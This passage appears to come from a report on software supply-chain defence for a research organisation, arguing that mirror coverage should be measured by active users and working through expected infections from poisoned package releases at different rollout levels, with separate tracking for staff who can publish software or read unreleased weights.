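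The share of active researchers whose installs all came through the mirror in a given month is a better measure of progress than the number of accounts. *System Usage & JupyterHub User Accommodation*, by Heine and Lavezzo, reports that an MIT notebook hub had over 300 registered users, but only 145 had logged in during the previous five months. 2i2c, which runs hubs for researchers, counts the unique usernames that log in each month and counts someone who uses two hubs only once. Even that doesn't show whether a person also works elsewhere. The team should also track how many people can still open private data from a laptop and how long the slowest exceptions take.

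Suppose an organisation has 300 researchers and expects four poisoned package releases a year. The mirror blocks all four for researchers who use it. Each researcher who doesn't use it has a 2% chance of installing each release, independently of the others.

| Coverage | Researchers outside | Expected infections a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 24 | Almost 100% |
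| 95% | 15 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.24 | 22% |

A 95% rollout prevents 95% of the infections, but the organisation will still probably have at least one infection within a year. To bring that chance below 10%, it could leave no more than one researcher out of the rollout.

The figures also count all researchers equally. Suppose 20 of the 300 can publish software or read unreleased weights. The last people to move are often those with unusual drivers or administrative duties, so the 15 left out may include more of these 20 than the one or so expected in a random selection. If they include ten, half of the people with the most dangerous access are still outside the new system when the organisation reports 95% coverage. The two OpenAI devices in the TanStack attack had also not yet received their new settings. The team should therefore report coverage for those 20 people separately, and give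 any exception among them an owner and an end date.
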